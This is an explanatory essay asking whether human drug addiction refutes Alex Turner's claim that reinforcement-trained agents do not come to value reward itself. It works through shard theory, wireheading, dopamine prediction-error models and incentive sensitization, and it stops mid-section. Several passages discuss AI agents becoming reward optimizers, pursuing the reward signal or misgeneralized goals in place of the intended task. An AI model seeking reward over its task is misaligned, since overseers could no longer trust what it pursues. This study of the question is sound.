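# Drug addiction as a counterexample to the claim that reward is not the optimization target

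## What does "reward is not the optimization target" claim, and why does addiction seem to refute it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which may be a program or an animal, by strengthening behaviour that led to a good result. The signal that does the strengthening is called reward, and many people have assumed that an agent trained on reward will end up wanting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that in general it will not. Turner was thinking mainly of AI, but the essay uses human examples throughout, and human drug addiction seems to be a counterexample. Brains learn from reward, and addictive drugs drive the brain's reward machinery. Some people who take them give up work, health and family for the next dose, which looks very much like wanting reward above everything else.

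### How a reward changes an agent

An agent in reinforcement learning follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In current AI systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters (the numbers inside it) determine those probabilities. After the agent acts, the training process scores what happened, and this score is the *reward signal*. In a brain, the term covers any internal event that similarly strengthens or weakens behaviour. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which of the agent's earlier thoughts or actions the reward will strengthen.

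Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, applies this rule after an action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave that action in that situation. $R$ is the reward that followed. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely next time, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The arrow means the new value replaces the old one.

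For example, a cleaning robot might come across some trash and either pick it up or drive past. It has a single parameter, which a standard S-shaped function turns into its probability of picking the trash up, initially 20%. If it picks the trash up and a human trainer gives a reward of 1, the rule with $\alpha$ at 0.5 adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parameter, and the chance of picking up trash next time rises to about 27%. A reward of zero would have left the parameter unchanged.

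Turner urges doubters to check what the mathematics says, and two features of the formula do explain much of the essay's appeal. One is that $R$ only scales the change. The policy takes in the situation $s$ and puts out an action, and nothing in the rule obliges it to represent $R$ at all, let alone to aim at it. The other is that the rule works on actions the agent has actually taken. As Quintin Pope, Turner's frequent collaborator, pointed out in the discussion beneath the essay, there is no gradient towards something the agent never tries. (Another commenter added the necessary exception: strengthening one action can spill over to similar ones.)

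### The two claims, and the pizza test

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks this wording has misled people into expecting that a capable trained agent will try to maximize reward, and has led designers to treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. Turner claims that such agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". On this account, reward is a reinforcer. It builds some habits of thought and action and not others, but it doesn't specify goals.

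The essay's main illustration is an evening out. Someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led there more likely in similar situations, such as that it would be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, and that a slice close to the mouth calls for a bite. Those thoughts are about friends and pizza, and the process does not also create and strengthen a thought about reward. To avoid the connotations of "reward", Turner suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater" and imagining a robot whose trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in the can. If the robot worked out what the button does and pressed it, it would become more likely to press it again, but Turner asks why a robot that has been reinforced for collecting trash would want that.

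Turner does describe how a person could come to value reward. If the person had thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" on the way to the shop, credit assignment would have strengthened a thought about reward, and repetition could turn them into someone who acts for reward's sake. Turner calls such a person a *reward optimizer*, meaning an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the pizza example, a reward optimizer would choose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without having any explicit idea of reward.

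The claim is about what usually happens and which motive dominates. Turner expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, and allows that some learning algorithm may exist that produces reward optimizers, but denies that the mathematics guarantees them. Value iteration, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each state is, passes value back from every state to its neighbours until the numbers settle, and the resulting policy provably collects as much reward as possible. In Turner's example, if cocaine on the far side of the world carried an enormous reward, that value would spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would travel to get the drug. Turner argues that real learners do not meet the theorem's conditions, because anything that tried every action at least once would soon die. One reader replied that the conditions hold "a little", because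 some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs.

A more damaging reply came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands its world well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour policies that pursue reward over time. Turner answers that selecting for something does not reliably produce a desire for it. Evolution, for example, selected for the spread of genes but produced creatures who mostly want other things. We therefore can't conclude that an agent wants reward just because training selects for it, but this leaves open how often the agent will want it anyway.

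In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used later relative PPO. (Turner has since revised other parts of the argument, mostly with language models in mind.) A *model-free* agent acts on stored tendencies or values, while a *model-based* agent predicts what its actions will lead to and picks among the predictions. The note could be used to exclude addiction, since people plan, but that would also exclude Turner's human evidence, including the claim that ordinary people refuse to stimulate their own reward because they have learned to care about other things. The distinction isn't firm for machines either. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a critic argued that a model-free method such as REINFORCE can train a network that plans internally, and that this internal planner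 may well optimize reward.

### What reinforcement builds instead

Turner claims that reinforcement does not usually build a desire for reward, and he and Pope proposed shard theory to explain what it builds instead. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarised their work in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or *shards*, formed by reinforcement. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, the person acquires a shard that pushes them towards friends when friends are available.

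Pope and Turner's best-known example is a baby who learns to seek juice. The baby moves more or less at random until some juice reaches its tongue. The sugar triggers innate reward circuitry, and the reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as reaching for a cup in plain view. The next time the baby sees a cup, it is more likely to reach, which brings more juice and more strengthening. Later, when the child has learned that juice is still there behind a closed refrigerator door, this learned tendency, or "juice shard", no longer depends on a cup being in view. It inclines the child toward any plan the child expects to end in juice.

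*Shard Theory*, an overview from the same research programme, uses a lollipop as its example and describes the mechanism in more detail. The built-in circuitry can detect sugar but has no concept of a lollipop, so its credit assignment must be crude. It might strengthen everything the brain computed in the last thirty seconds, except whatever was already running just before that. Much of this is noise that later experience weeds out, leaving a response to something that reliably comes before sugar, such as a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. If crying tends to bring the disk closer, crying and reaching for it link up into a larger shard.

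*Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward signal directly instead of earning it. Suppose the juice drinker, now grown, hears of an electrode that would fire the same circuitry that sugar does. The juice shard formed around cups and juice, years before the person knew that the brain had a reward system, so it gives the person no reason to want that circuitry stimulated. Using the electrode wouldn't lead to more juice, and would probably lead to less, because it would strengthen electrode-seeking until the person stopped seeking juice. The juice shard should therefore count against the plan, as should the shards for friends and most other things. Turner gives the same argument for the trash robot, which can foresee that pressing its own button would turn it into a machine that no longer puts trash away. Shard theorists explain the refusal of cocaine similarly. The argument applies only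 to an agent that can foresee the change. Turner acknowledges this limit in a footnote, which advises parents to keep cocaine away from a child who is too young to understand addiction.

### The objection from addiction

Set out in steps, the case against Turner runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a reinforcement learner: an internal reward signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it.
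2. Addictive drugs set off that signal chemically, without the food, company or achievement that would ordinarily set it off.
3. Some people who take these drugs come to put them ahead of nearly everything they used to care about.
4. What those people are after is the reward signal.
5. An agent that reliably takes the reward signal over anything else it could accomplish is a reward optimizer.
6. Therefore reinforcement learning has turned some human beings into reward optimizers.

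Christiano would dispute the opening premise. In the exchange under Turner's essay, he objected that human brains do much more than search for high reward, and cited people's fear of death and their hopes for their children as motives that reinforcement alone explains badly. He was criticizing Turner's use of humans as support for the thesis, but the objection applies equally to using them as a counterexample. Steven Byrnes, who writes on brain-like AI, defended a middle position that is enough for the objection from addiction. He held that learning within a lifetime does run largely on a reward function, one that involves hunger, sex and friendship, but that the brain also has plenty of circuitry that does not learn at all.

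The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because it is only about "some" learners, while Turner's claim was about what happens "in general". A handful of reward optimizers among billions of learners would refute a universal law but not a general tendency. Whether a tendency is reassuring depends on what the thesis is used for. In an exchange about heroin, a commenter, Matthew Gray, took Turner to be reassured that addiction happens only sometimes. Gray found it alarming that it happens at all, given that the worry is about machines far more capable than people. Turner replied that if people differ so much in their susceptibility to heroin, a designer who understood the causes could make the susceptibility very low without much effort. Turner acknowledged that this assumes the designer has that understanding.

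### The drug, the feeling or the signal

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which everyday observation does little to support. A person who looks for heroin and finds it gets the drug, a feeling and a burst of the reward signal all together, so watching the search does not reveal which of them the person was looking for. The same problem arises in AI research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, but nobody could have told this from its behaviour in training, where running right always led to the coin.

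Suppose first that the addicted person wants the drug, much as the baby wants juice. Then reward has done what Turner says it does. It followed the injection, and credit assignment strengthened the thoughts and actions that had led there, producing a heroin shard. Giving up dinner or a job for heroin does not make this person a reward optimizer, because heroin has taken the place that pizza had in Turner's example. The matching test would offer a choice between heroin that no longer triggers the reward signal and the signal without heroin, and this person would take the heroin. The choice would have to come early, because without reinforcement the craving might fade, whatever its object was. Addiction of this kind would support Turner's account of what reward does. It would also show that reinforcement can build one goal strong enough to override all the others, which is a problem for anyone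 relying on the other shards to hold it in check.

Or the person may want the feeling itself, such as the rush or relief from misery. This case is harder to classify, and Turner's essay is least settled here. In a footnote, Turner imagines offering someone about to eat pizza either the pizza with no pleasure or the pleasure with no pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. This is the pizza test with "pleasure" in place of "reward", and if Turner's guess is right, most people fail it. If pleasure were the reward signal, ordinary diners would be choosing as reward optimizers do, at least over pizza, and the counterexample wouldn't need addiction. Turner avoids this conclusion by doubting that pleasure is the same as *prediction error*, which many learning rules use in place of raw reward. Prediction error is the gap between the reward a brain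 gets or now expects and the reward it expected before.

The doubt is reasonable, since "reward" can mean two things when applied to people. In de Font Reaulx's slides on what a reward function could correspond to in humans, reward should be both a signal that updates the learner and is simple enough to be innate, and something of basic value that the learner tries to achieve. Pleasure is a natural candidate for the second role but may be a poor one for the first. An addicted person who wanted only the feeling would show that learned goals can shift from things in the world to the learner's own states. That would be a step towards wireheading, and it is hard to reconcile with the picture of shards directed at things like juice and friends. But wanting the feeling would not yet amount to wanting the signal that updates the learner.

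Only a desire for the reward signal itself contradicts Turner's claim outright. A person with that desire would give up heroin for anything that raised the signal more, such as a brain electrode, and would refuse heroin known not to raise it, even if it were pleasant. The person would not need to know any neuroscience, because a reward optimizer is defined only by its pattern of choices.

Turner seems to accept that some people come close to this. Turner writes that the "strongest evidence left" for agents that intrinsically value reward is that "some humans do strongly (but not uniquely) value cognition-updating", and so does not rule such agents out. Read literally, this grants premise 4 for at least a few people, though they value other things too. But the footnote about pleasure and pizza is attached to this sentence, and it begins with Turner admitting to not knowing how pleasure and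 prediction error are related in the brain. Turner may therefore have conceded more than the evidence requires, depending on whether addictive drugs act on pleasure or on prediction error, and on whether the brain keeps the two separate.

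## What do addictive drugs do to the brain's learning signal?

Cocaine, heroin and nicotine are chemically very different, but they all raise levels of dopamine, which a small group of midbrain cells releases into regions that govern motivation and movement. Since the 1990s, the dominant view has been that short bursts of dopamine signal a prediction error and that the brain learns from them. Neuroscientists previously thought of dopamine as a pleasure chemical. On the newer view, a drug that raises dopamine interferes with learning, and would do so even if nobody enjoyed it.

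### The temporal-difference error

This prediction error comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto developed in the early 1980s, partly from data on how animals learn. The learner keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of how much reward it can expect from each situation $s$ onwards. When it moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

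Here $V(s)$ is what the learner expected before, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ is what it has just received plus what it expects now. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate of $V(s)$. The error can be positive even when no reward has arrived, if the learner now expects more than it did before. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the learner had undervalued the situations that came before it.

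*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched this formula to recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the start of training, when the monkey expects nothing. By the end of training, the light has a value of 1, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light still comes on without warning and raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so it now produces an error of 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

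The neurons followed the same pattern. Before training, most of them fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired it after the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. They also responded the same way to apple and juice, so a burst contains no information about which reward has come. This is consistent with Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts preceded it, and those thoughts determine the goal's content.

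A learner driven by prediction errors should learn nothing from a reward it fully expects, and an effect called *blocking* supports this. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and the error is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the added cue. This is stronger evidence that dopamine drives learning than the recordings are. A drug might have a similar effect, since the rats received a burst of dopamine activity when nothing surprising had happened and learned as if something had.

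### How cocaine, opioids and nicotine raise dopamine

Neurons that release dopamine normally take much of it back up. Cocaine blocks this reuptake, so the released dopamine stays active longer. Opioids such as heroin and morphine act on the mu-opioid receptor and raise dopamine indirectly, largely by suppressing neighbouring cells that inhibit dopamine neurons. Nicotine activates receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Some of these receptors are in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region where dopamine neurons originate, and activating them strengthens the neurons' bursts of firing.

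How a drug raises dopamine may matter, because a prediction error is a brief event, not a general level of dopamine. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) points out that cocaine, unlike nicotine, reduces the firing of dopamine neurons, partly because the extra dopamine activates receptors that inhibit the cells that released it. A drug can therefore greatly raise dopamine levels without reproducing the bursts that Schultz and colleagues recorded.

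An account of addiction based only on dopamine will be incomplete, especially for opioids, because dopamine is not the only thing that makes these drugs reinforcing. Seriès's *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry* reproduces part of a review that describes two results this account does not explain. Opioids delivered into the nucleus accumbens, a main target of the dopamine neurons, still reinforce behaviour after experimenters have destroyed all the dopamine fibres there. Mice that lack the protein responsible for dopamine reuptake, and so have high dopamine all the time, still learn to take cocaine.

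### Redish's model: an error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, accepted this from the start, but worked out what the dopamine alone would do if dopamine is the temporal-difference error and a drug adds to it. With an ordinary reward, learning limits itself. As the estimate approaches the true value, the error shrinks to nothing and learning stops. Redish supposed that a drug adds an amount $D$ that no expectation can cancel:

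$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big)$$

The error is whichever of the two quantities is larger, so it can never fall below $D$.

Suppose a single situation leads straight to the reward and then ends, so the $V(s')$ term drops out. The learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1 and $D$ is 0.5.

| Times received | Learned value of an ordinary reward | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
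| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 |

The ordinary reward's value settles at 1. The drug's value passes 1 at the eleventh dose, and from then on the error stays at its minimum of 0.5, so each further dose adds 0.05 and the value grows without limit. This growth depends entirely on the minimum. If the drug added 0.5 to the error and there were no minimum, its value would level off at 1.5, just as it would for an ordinary reward 1.5 times as large.

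In Redish's simulations, the agent could take one action that led to an ordinary reward or another that led to the drug. $D$ was much smaller there, 0.025 against a reward of 1, so the preference for the drug built up over hundreds of choices. The agent would still choose a large enough alternative reward at any stage, but the more experience it had, the larger that reward had to be. Redish suggests that this may be why treatment programmes that offer people vouchers for staying off drugs have only partial success. Raising the cost also made the agent take the drug less often, but the effect was smaller than for ordinary rewards.

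Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow forever, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. In a version of the model where dopamine became 1% less effective with every dose, values stayed finite and the agent behaved much as before. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) also modified the model, so that long exposure to cocaine raised the threshold that rewards must exceed.

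### What the blocking tests left of the model

If a drug always produces a positive error, a rat should keep learning about new cues no matter how well it can already predict the drug, so blocking should fail. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine and found that blocking occurred. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (2010), Marks, Kearns and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and cut the dose on the other. Under Redish's equation, the remaining lever should still have gained value, since even a small dose adds something. Redish acknowledges in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that the data did not fit his model.

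We would expect both results if cocaine had no minimum error and were just a large ordinary reward, whose value levels off with experience and drops when the dose drops. Cocaine would then differ from Turner's pizza only in strength.

Jaffe and colleagues suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test because of its effect on firing, so they tried nicotine in an experiment with 134 rats. For ten days, some rats got a light or a tone together with food or an infusion of nicotine, while control rats got the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, every rat got its reward with a second cue, which the first group got together with the familiar one. The researchers then gave the rats two levers, one that briefly turned on the second cue and one that did nothing, and measured the share of presses that went to the working lever. A share of 50% would mean that the rats didn't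 prefer the lever that turned on the cue. With food, the share was 69% among controls and 59% among rats that already had a predictive cue, which indicates blocking. With nicotine, the share was 55% among controls and 57% among the other rats, which shows no sign of blocking.

This result is weaker than it first appears. The nicotine controls had nothing to block their learning, yet they pressed the working lever barely more than half the time, so there was little learning for blocking to remove. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine also wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The best evidence came from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They made 74% of their presses on the second cue's lever, but the figure for the first cue was 91%, and seven rats are too few to establish or rule out a drop of that size.

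In a 2021 chapter, Redish writes that the experiment came out "exactly as predicted", with normal blocking for nicotine in most rats and none in the high responders. But in the averages that Jaffe and colleagues report, the nicotine rats as a whole learned little about the second cue under either condition, so the averages do not show normal blocking.

Another of Redish's predictions has more support. After training, an ordinary reward produces a dopamine burst only at the cue, but a drug should produce one at the cue and another when the drug arrives. Phillips and colleagues had found both bursts in rats that associated a light and sound with cocaine, and Aragona and colleagues found them again in 2009. However, the cue's burst occurred in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug's in the shell, so the drug's burst may not contribute to the learning that the cue's burst reflects.

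Most animals that take drugs in the laboratory stop when the drug becomes hard to get. A small proportion will do almost anything for it, and that proportion roughly matches the proportion of human users who become addicted. Redish now thinks that runaway valuation happens only in this minority, and that excess dopamine is one of several ways decision-making can fail and produce addiction. This narrower claim fits the mixed results but is harder to refute, because rats that show normal blocking may not belong to the minority.

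### Is dopamine a prediction error at all?

Redish's model assumes that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, so any doubts about that assumption also apply to the model. Dudhabhate and Costa describe the finding that dopamine can closely resemble a reward prediction error as probably among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also review a growing list of exceptions. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. The resemblance is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, which is also the pathway most closely associated with addictive drugs. The exceptions therefore weaken Redish's model less than they weaken a general theory of dopamine.

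Even in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the theory predicts no error there. Theorists can explain the ramps as prediction errors by assuming that value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Others think the ramps reflect value or motivation directly. If they are right, a drug that raises dopamine might immediately increase an animal's motivation as well as change what it learns.

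Other work questions which prediction errors dopamine signals. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned about neutral cues, before any reward was involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting reward. If dopamine signals both kinds of error, a drug-induced surge may teach the brain more than that the drug is valuable. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reports a more restricted signal in another region, the dorsolateral striatum. Dopamine there matched the difference between the reward and a prediction based only on the current stimulus, not the difference between the reward and the animal's overall expectation of it.

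The most direct recent challenge to standard temporal-difference models is *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water, leaving either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 trials on average before they began licking in anticipation, while those with ten-minute gaps needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone emerged after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Total training time was about the same in both groups, so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow learning. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this, because they treat the learning rate as a free parameter and let learning accumulate trial by trial. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which a reward triggers learning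 about which cues came before it.

If the same rule holds for drugs, the worked example above is wrong to add 0.05 for each dose after the eleventh regardless of timing, because a brain might learn no more from ten doses in an hour than from one. Burke and colleagues still hold that dopamine controls this kind of learning. The idea that drugs act on a learning signal has more support than any particular equation describing the result. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025), which takes a more clinical approach, argues that models of addiction as a compulsion caused by faulty dopamine error signals may fit people's experience of it poorly.

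### What in a brain is the reward?

In REINFORCE, a single number both scores the outcome and scales the update. Temporal-difference learning uses two separate numbers. In the brain, innate responses to things like sugar supply $r$, which scores the outcome, while the prediction error $\delta$ drives strengthening and weakening. Pleasure may be distinct from both. Whether an addicted brain pursues "reward" depends on which of these three the word refers to.

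If reward is $r$, Redish's agent is a poor reward optimizer. In the worked example, the drug carries a reward of 1, but from the 31st dose onwards the agent values it above an ordinary reward of 2. Redish points this out and contrasts the model with economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which people take drugs because they judge that doing so maximizes value. Redish's agent eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one because it overestimates the drug's value.

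Turner's own substitute for "reward", "cognition-updater", fits $\delta$ better, since $\delta$ is what changes the learner's estimates. But prediction error would be a peculiar thing to want. Suppose we add up the errors over an episode that starts in situation $s_0$, ignoring discounting and holding the estimates fixed. The values of the intermediate situations cancel, which leaves

$$\sum \delta = \sum r - V(s_0)$$

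The total prediction error over an episode is the reward received minus the reward expected at the start, so within one episode an agent that wanted prediction error would make the same choices as one that wanted reward. Over many episodes, though, its expectations would become accurate, and the total error from anything familiar would average zero. A drug that worked as Redish proposed would still produce a positive error every time. If anyone did want prediction error for its own sake, we would expect them to settle on an addictive drug.

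That doesn't mean addicted people want it. Redish's agent chooses by the stored values of the situations its actions lead to, and nothing in it represents $D$, so it ends up at the drug without aiming at the error. Suppose it could choose between the drug without the dopamine surge and an unfamiliar electrode that produced the surge without the drug. It would choose the drug at first, because it has a high stored value for the drug and none for the electrode. With enough experience of both, the drug's value would fall back to that of an ordinary reward, the electrode's would keep rising, and the agent would switch. So whether it chooses as a reward optimizer would depends on how much it has already tried.

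Pleasure is a weaker candidate for the learning signal. Redish states that $\delta$ "is not equivalent to pleasure". In an example from the 2021 chapter, someone who puts the right money into a soda machine and gets the expected soda has a prediction error of zero but still enjoys the drink. In experiments on rats, changes to dopamine altered reinforcement without altering facial signs of enjoyment. Turner was therefore right to doubt that pleasure and prediction error are the same, and diners who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza are not necessarily reward optimizers.

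De Font-Reaulx argues that reward has two roles, updating the learner and being its target, and that in humans different things can fill them. Innate signals from food or injury are well suited to updating. But if they were also our target, science and love would be only ways to trigger them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that did so. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, are more plausible targets. But if we acquire them by learning, that learning must already have had a target.

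De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about "basic value", a quantity the mind aims at but cannot observe directly, just as signals from the retina are evidence about an object's distance. On this view, a drug supplies misleading evidence. The addicted person overestimates the drug's value, as Redish's agent does, but is not pursuing the signal itself, which would make premise 4 of the objection false.

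Addiction is a hard case for part of this theory, though. De Font-Reaulx claims that once we know where a manufactured reward signal came from, we can disregard it, as we can with an optical illusion. Many addicted people know that a drug is acting on their brain and crave it anyway. An appendix to the same slides describes a learner closer to their situation, which feeds its reward signals straight into the temporal-difference update. Such a learner can arrive at the right values if the signals are unbiased, but it does not if they are systematically misleading, as sugar might be for a learner whose basic value is healthy eating. A brain that learned this way could keep overvaluing a drug no matter what the person knew about it.

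## Do addicted people and animals want the drug, the pleasure or the reward signal?

An addicted person's craving for a drug can grow while their enjoyment of it stays the same or fades. To explain this, Robinson and Berridge (1993) proposed in *The neural basis of drug craving* that *wanting*, the motivational pull of a thing or its cues, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it, have partly separate brain mechanisms. In their theory, called *incentive sensitization*, repeated drug use exaggerates only the wanting. The theory bears directly on premise 4 of the objection, that addicted people are after the reward signal itself, because it concerns what attracts them.

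### How repeated doses turn into craving

The theory grew out of a finding from the 1980s that repeated, spaced doses of drugs such as amphetamine and cocaine sensitized rats, so that the same dose made them run about more and release more dopamine. This was puzzling because most neuroscientists still thought that dopamine caused pleasure, which implied that a sensitized user should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that nobody thought "more pleasure, less drug" described addiction.

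The finding makes more sense if dopamine causes wanting. In their theory, dopamine gives things *incentive salience*, which makes sights, sounds and actions noticeable and attractive. Each dose of a drug raises dopamine, and learning links the surge to whatever was present, such as the pipe, the room or the act of lighting up. In susceptible people, repeated doses with gaps between them make the dopamine system more reactive, and it stays that way for months or years after the last dose. These cues then trigger much stronger wanting. Liking depends on other circuitry, so it does not grow with the wanting.

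A sensitized system overreacts at particular moments rather than constantly, such as when someone sees drug equipment or vividly imagines using the drug. Stress or excitement makes the reaction stronger. Robinson and Berridge write "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something more basic than a considered desire. This "wanting" can be unconscious and can conflict with a sincere decision to quit.

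They offer this as an explanation of compulsive addiction, not of all drug use. By the estimates they cite, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain develop a drug problem. The theory differs from Redish's model, in which each dose adds to a stored value. Sensitization changes how strongly the brain reacts when a cue appears, so craving can rise suddenly without any new learning.

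### Pleasure without dopamine

The first evidence came from rats that had almost no dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) asked whether such rats could still enjoy anything. They used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. Such rats can walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them artificially.

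To measure liking, the researchers put liquids directly into the rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine. The rats without dopamine reacted normally to both. After taste-aversion training, they gaped at a sweet liquid they had previously liked. Diazepam, a sedative that does not act through dopamine, increased their liking reactions, as it does in intact rats. So the rats no longer wanted things, but they could still like them and learn new dislikes.

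Studies of people have found similar evidence. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients in studies that Robinson and Berridge review gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings, even when they were apathetic about such things in daily life. Other studies found that suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted drugs but not how much they liked them.

Findings about sweet tastes may not apply to a cocaine high, and the 1998 paper discusses the euphoria from dopamine-raising drugs among phenomena that may not fit its account. Still, the experiments give good reason to think that the pleasure of a reward is distinct from the dopamine signal that accompanies it.

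### Wanting a lever

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and food then drops into a cup elsewhere. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, learn to go to the cup when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and often nibble it as if it were food. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* points out that expecting food can't fully explain sign-tracking, because touching the lever doesn't produce food.

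The two kinds of rat also differ in their dopamine responses. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarises measurements over six training sessions. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as in Schultz's monkeys. In goal-trackers, both stayed about level. This could mean that only the sign-trackers were learning from prediction errors. But *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* notes that both groups had learned that the lever meant food, so a pure prediction-error signal should have moved to the lever in both. The review favours incentive salience, partly because blocking dopamine disrupts approach to the lever while sparing approach to the cup. However, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* showed that one kind of dopamine receptor, D1, matters for learning both responses.

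Rats that sign-track also tend to seek drugs more, by several measures. *From skinner box to daily life* reports that the human equivalent is associated with impulsivity and addictive tendencies. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-trackers kept approaching the lever even after the food had been made less attractive, which suggests that the lever had become attractive in its own right. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that this finding is disputed. Better evidence comes from uncertain cues. A lever that brings food half the time attracts rats more than one that always does, even though it predicts only half as much reward, so how attractive a cue is doesn't depend only on how much reward the animal expects.

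Mike Robinson (not Terry) and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, extended this to a cue for something disgusting. Steven Byrnes describes the set-up in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. A lever came out of the wall with a sound for eight seconds, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats had never been short of salt, and they soon treated the lever as a threat. One stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. The next time the lever appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it.

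A temporal-difference learner relying only on stored values would have avoided the lever. Its value for the lever would have been strongly negative, and would not have changed until it tasted the salt again in its new state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had already described how the state of the body could change a cue's pull directly, without this relearning. The change can't be simple amplification, because multiplying a negative value by a stronger appetite makes it more negative. The rats' brains must also have recorded that the lever meant salt. Byrnes suggests that the learned part of the brain predicts salt, and innate circuits then determine whether salt is good given the state of the body.

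Byrnes thinks this works only for things a few seconds away. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

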